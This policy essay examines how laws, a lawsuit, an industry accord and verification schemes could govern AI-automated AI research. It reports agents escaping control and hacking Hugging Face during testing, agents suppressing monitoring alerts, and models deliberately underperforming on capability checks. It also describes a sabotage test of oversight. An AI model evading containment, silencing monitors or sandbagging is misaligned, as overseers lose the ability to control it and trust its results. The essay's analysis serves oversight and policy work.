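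SB 53 covers internal models but hardly addresses the speed of research. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Doubling a laboratory's research speed would not by itself meet this definition, and the company could leave the speed-up out of its summary. The $10^{26}$ threshold is also a weakness, because better training methods could produce a very capable research agent with less computing.

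It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. The attack happened during a test of hacking ability. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' conduct was deceptive and whether it raised the risk of a catastrophe.

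New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The June version would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments removed this ban and brought the text close to California's, including its coverage of internal use. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, which is far more useful than California's 15 days when an agent may still be running. Anyone assessing another state's bill, such as Illinois' SB 315, can check whether its duties depend on "deployment" alone or also on "development" and "use".

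California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have encouraged developers to have their AI models certified by giving certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. The bill would have let the state license private bodies to certify the models. Bodkin and colleagues cite a similar proposal by Hadfield and Clark (2026), who want governments to make verification by licensed private regulators compulsory. Protection from lawsuits is most valuable for a product with millions of users, so a developer would have much less reason to seek it for a model that only its own staff use.

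### The EU AI Act and its code

Bodkin and colleagues' objection fits European law best. The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. An introductory passage adds that using one's own model for "purely internal processes" doesn't count as placing it on the market, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

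A developer that intends to sell a model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold for systemic risk, normally $10^{25}$ training operations. The developer may know this before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

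The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including at points in training that they choose in advance. The code also treats self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models as possible sources of a loss of control. This addresses recursive self-improvement more directly than anything in SB 53, but it applies only to models the code covers.

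Suppose a laboratory finishes a research model in January, uses it only internally to write training code, and in September releases a successor that the model helped to build. California would receive a confidential summary of any assessment of the January model. In Europe, the Act would cover the successor during its training but might never cover the January model. The laboratory could argue that the January model was an internal tool, and the Commission could reply that it was essential to making the product. If the January model had introduced a fault into the successor's training, testers might find the effect in September without being able to identify the cause.

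### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on an unfair competition law and a public nuisance law, both much older than modern AI.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, removed protections during training and experiments, and broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that the work was under control. According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing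 its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

No court has ruled on these allegations, and OpenAI might dispute some of the details. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it, but according to OpenAI's technical report, one of the company's own alarms began the investigation. Bonta also cites agents that suppressed monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI has attributed at least one case of this kind to an agent misunderstanding an instruction. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

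The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. More important than the money, the state wants a court order to change how OpenAI tests and monitors its models. Such an order would apply directly to unreleased models, whether or not SB 53 covers them.

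The complaint's introduction cites recursive self-improvement as a reason safeguards are essential, but the harms it describes come from weak containment and monitoring. OpenAI could fix both without limiting how quickly it hands over its research to AI.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company commits to four things:

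- controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment "during training and deployment" and keep the models from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The Accord includes training, so it covers unreleased models more clearly than any of the laws do. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the Accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the event but didn't sign.

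The four commitments also leave a company a lot of freedom. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a method of testing. Bodkin and colleagues describe a scale by Brundage and colleagues with four levels of assurance, from limited to very high. From the second level up, auditors need deep access for months and the authority to interview staff. A signatory could hire an auditor who provides only the first level and still say it had met its commitments. The commitments don't require a company to publish the audit, tell the government how much research AI is doing, or stop a run.

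California's claim that OpenAI misled people is based on OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards, so a company that signed the Accord and then neglected it might face a similar claim in court. The signatories also agreed that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Reporting research automation to government

The mildest of the proposals that go further would have companies tell a government how much of their research AI is doing. Hyperdimensional observes that research will probably not become automated in one recognisable event, and that the change will happen almost entirely out of public view. If so, regular reports would be more useful than a duty to give warning on the day it happens.

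Chan and colleagues (2026), whom Bodkin and colleagues discuss, suggest measuring, among other things, AI's performance on research tasks, gains in computing efficiency, and the views of staff. They also suggest that a laboratory direct an AI system to subvert the laboratory's research, for instance by sabotaging experiments, and record whether the oversight systems in daily use catch it. Afterwards, the laboratory would work out how long it took to find each fault.

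An inspector would need the raw records behind these figures, because a company can make the numbers look smaller without lying. It could choose a narrow definition of research, or count hours of agent work and leave out how often people followed the agents' advice. The reports would take some staff time and create a file that competitors and foreign governments would like to steal, but these drawbacks are small compared with delaying a model.

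Reports also lag behind the work they describe. If a company files a quarterly report six weeks after the quarter ends, the oldest information in it is four and a half months old. A company working at twice its former pace would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in nine months.

It is harder to decide what a government should do with the numbers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) surveyed 25 AI researchers, and 14 of them ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, according to Bodkin and colleagues. But the researchers doubted that anyone could define a good red line for it. One said that a more concrete red line would have less to do with the intelligence explosion people fear. This is a good reason not to write a single number into law, but regulators could still use the figures to decide where to look more closely.

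### Proposals to control the pace

In July 2026, the letter "Pacing the Frontier" raised the question of how fast AI should be developed. Amodei addressed the same question in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He invited evaluators into the laboratories and proposed that companies coordinate the pace of progress and that countries cooperate on it.

Bodkin and colleagues list capability checkpoints as part of Amodei's proposal. In general, a checkpoint requires a developer to stop at an agreed level of ability until it has met agreed conditions. (Saved copies of a model's weights are also called checkpoints.) An inspector would have to use good elicitation to measure the abilities of unreleased models. A developer could hide a lot by testing late or badly, and the model might underperform on purpose.

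If only one company stops developing self-improving AI, it loses customers to those that continue. If competitors agree to slow down, they may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Even an agreement solely among companies would therefore probably need a government's permission.

The international step needs a rule that several governments can interpret the same way. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed that an AI system should need a person's explicit approval and help before it could copy or improve itself. An engineer could satisfy this wording by approving every change without reading it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that meaningful compliance requires people to understand what they approve, and their comprehension audits are meant to test that understanding.

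Lifland and colleagues (2026) propose two limits aimed more directly at AI research. One would cap the computing a company may use to make models more capable, and the other would require the company to wait before using a new model for AI research.

The delay works by weakening the feedback from each model to the next. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every four months and has to wait a year before using it for research. Its researchers would always work with a model three generations old. If the newest model would double their speed and the older one increases it by only 30%, research goes about 35% slower than it would with the newest model.

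To check this, an inspector would need to know which model every research agent runs on. That is possible inside one company if its records are complete. The rule would also need to define "research", because an employee who asks the new model to fix a slow program may be improving a product or speeding up next month's training run.

The cap on computing has the same problem with labels, because a company could describe an experiment as safety work. Many experiments improve both safety and capability. Better tests for reward hacking, for example, make a model safer and its training more effective. A strict cap would therefore hold back some safety research, and a generous exemption would allow much of the work the cap was supposed to limit.

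Detecting an intelligence explosion, the subject of a 22-author paper published on 28 September, requires a different measurement. An inspector would have to find out whether each improvement is arriving sooner than the last, after allowing for extra staff and chips, because a high level of ability doesn't show that an explosion has begun. In the earlier example of self-sustaining growth, the doublings took 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months, so an inspector would need 29 months of records to see the interval shrink twice. A company could hide the trend by withholding results from its unreleased models. Sharing these results with a regulator in confidence would be a small burden, but a rule that required a clear trend before any action would probably take effect too late.

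### How to verify an agreed limit

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. A pause would require several laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thinks that even detecting a violation, which is easier than proving compliance, would be much harder than in traditional arms control. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips used for them have many ordinary uses.

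Most technical proposals start with the chips because a large run needs so many of them. The number of operations in a run is roughly

$$C=N\,r\,u\,t,$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $r$ is the number of operations each can do per second, $u$ is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and $t$ is the length of the run in seconds. With 30,000 chips, $r=10^{15}$ and $u=0.4$, a run takes about 96 days to reach California's threshold of $10^{26}$. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has, and how long they ran, can calculate the most it could have done.

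Large data centres are hard to hide. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 100,000 chips use 140 megawatts, which would show up in electricity records, and the buildings would be visible in satellite images. But neither source would reveal whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to tell apart from serving customers, because much of its computing goes into generating rollouts, which is the same kind of work as answering users.

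The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a record of the weights in their memory, so that inspectors could check a random sample of chips. Suppose a company secretly uses 2,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run. Checking 150 chips would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 2,000, provided that the records are honest and show what each chip was doing. If the company kept those 2,000 chips in an undeclared building, inspectors would have no chance of sampling them. They would therefore also have to track chips from the factory to the data centre.

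A developer could also hand over the training data, settings and saved checkpoints from a declared run. Inspectors would choose a few stretches at random, repeat the training, and see whether each stretch led from one checkpoint to the next. Repeating 1% of the run would take about 1% of its computing. The results won't match exactly because of small numerical differences between chips, so inspectors need to allow a tolerance, which leaves some room for cheating. The check would show that a declared run took place as described, but it couldn't rule out a second, undeclared run.

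A fixed cap on computing doesn't hold ability constant, even with perfect accounting. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year, then after three years a run at the cap can achieve what would originally have taken eight times as much computing. Automated research would be directed at finding such methods, so the parties would have to lower the cap regularly and argue about how far.

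Anthropic gives the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as an example of successful verification. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each country stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories, where they could check any vehicle or container large enough to hold a missile. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could miss a finished model, because it can be sent out over a cable. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it. Anthropic warns that the world took decades to build such verification systems and the trust behind them, and does not have that long for AI.

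Inspections would also create a security risk, because each inspector could leak records of a model's weights or training data, which are among the most valuable things a developer owns. Companies would want inspectors to use sealed equipment that reports only whether the rules were followed, but then the inspectors' governments would have to trust the equipment.

### The case against slowing down

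The American administration's main argument is that it is in a race. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said at the signing of the Accord, adding that there would probably be no second place (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up his terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

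The usual reply is that winning is no use if the winner can't control what it has built. Both concerns are valid, so the choice depends on how the risks compare. Suppose slowing down would cut the chance of losing control by 5 percentage points but raise the chance of a dangerous rival winning by 20. Slowing down would then be worthwhile only if losing control were more than four times as bad as losing the race. Nobody knows the real numbers, but good verification would reduce the added risk of a rival winning, since a rival that has verifiably slowed down can't use the pause to get ahead. The race is therefore a strong argument against stopping unilaterally, but a much weaker one against working on verification.

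Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It says a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would only change which developer is ahead.

Delay would also postpone benefits such as new medicines, and for some patients a year's delay would be too long. But a limit on training new models doesn't have to limit the use of existing ones, which still have much unused potential. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks with the partners testing it. Defenders are now limited by how fast people can repair the flaws, so a more capable model would help there only if it also sped up the repairs.

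Another objection is that strict enforcement would give governments a dangerous amount of power. A state that tracks every advanced chip and decides who may train a model could favour its friends or keep the best systems for itself. This is a serious problem for any permanent worldwide limit, but much less so for reporting duties or inspections of a handful of companies, especially if courts can review what the inspectors do.

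Supporters of self-regulation add that the companies understand their systems better than any official does, and that technical rules go out of date quickly. They are probably right about both. A legal cap based on this year's training methods could be useless in two years. But a regulator doesn't need to know how to train a model to require that someone outside the company can read its incident records, or that an automatic stop has passed a recent test. Such rules would stay useful as the models changed, and would slow research only at laboratories whose records or controls were inadequate.
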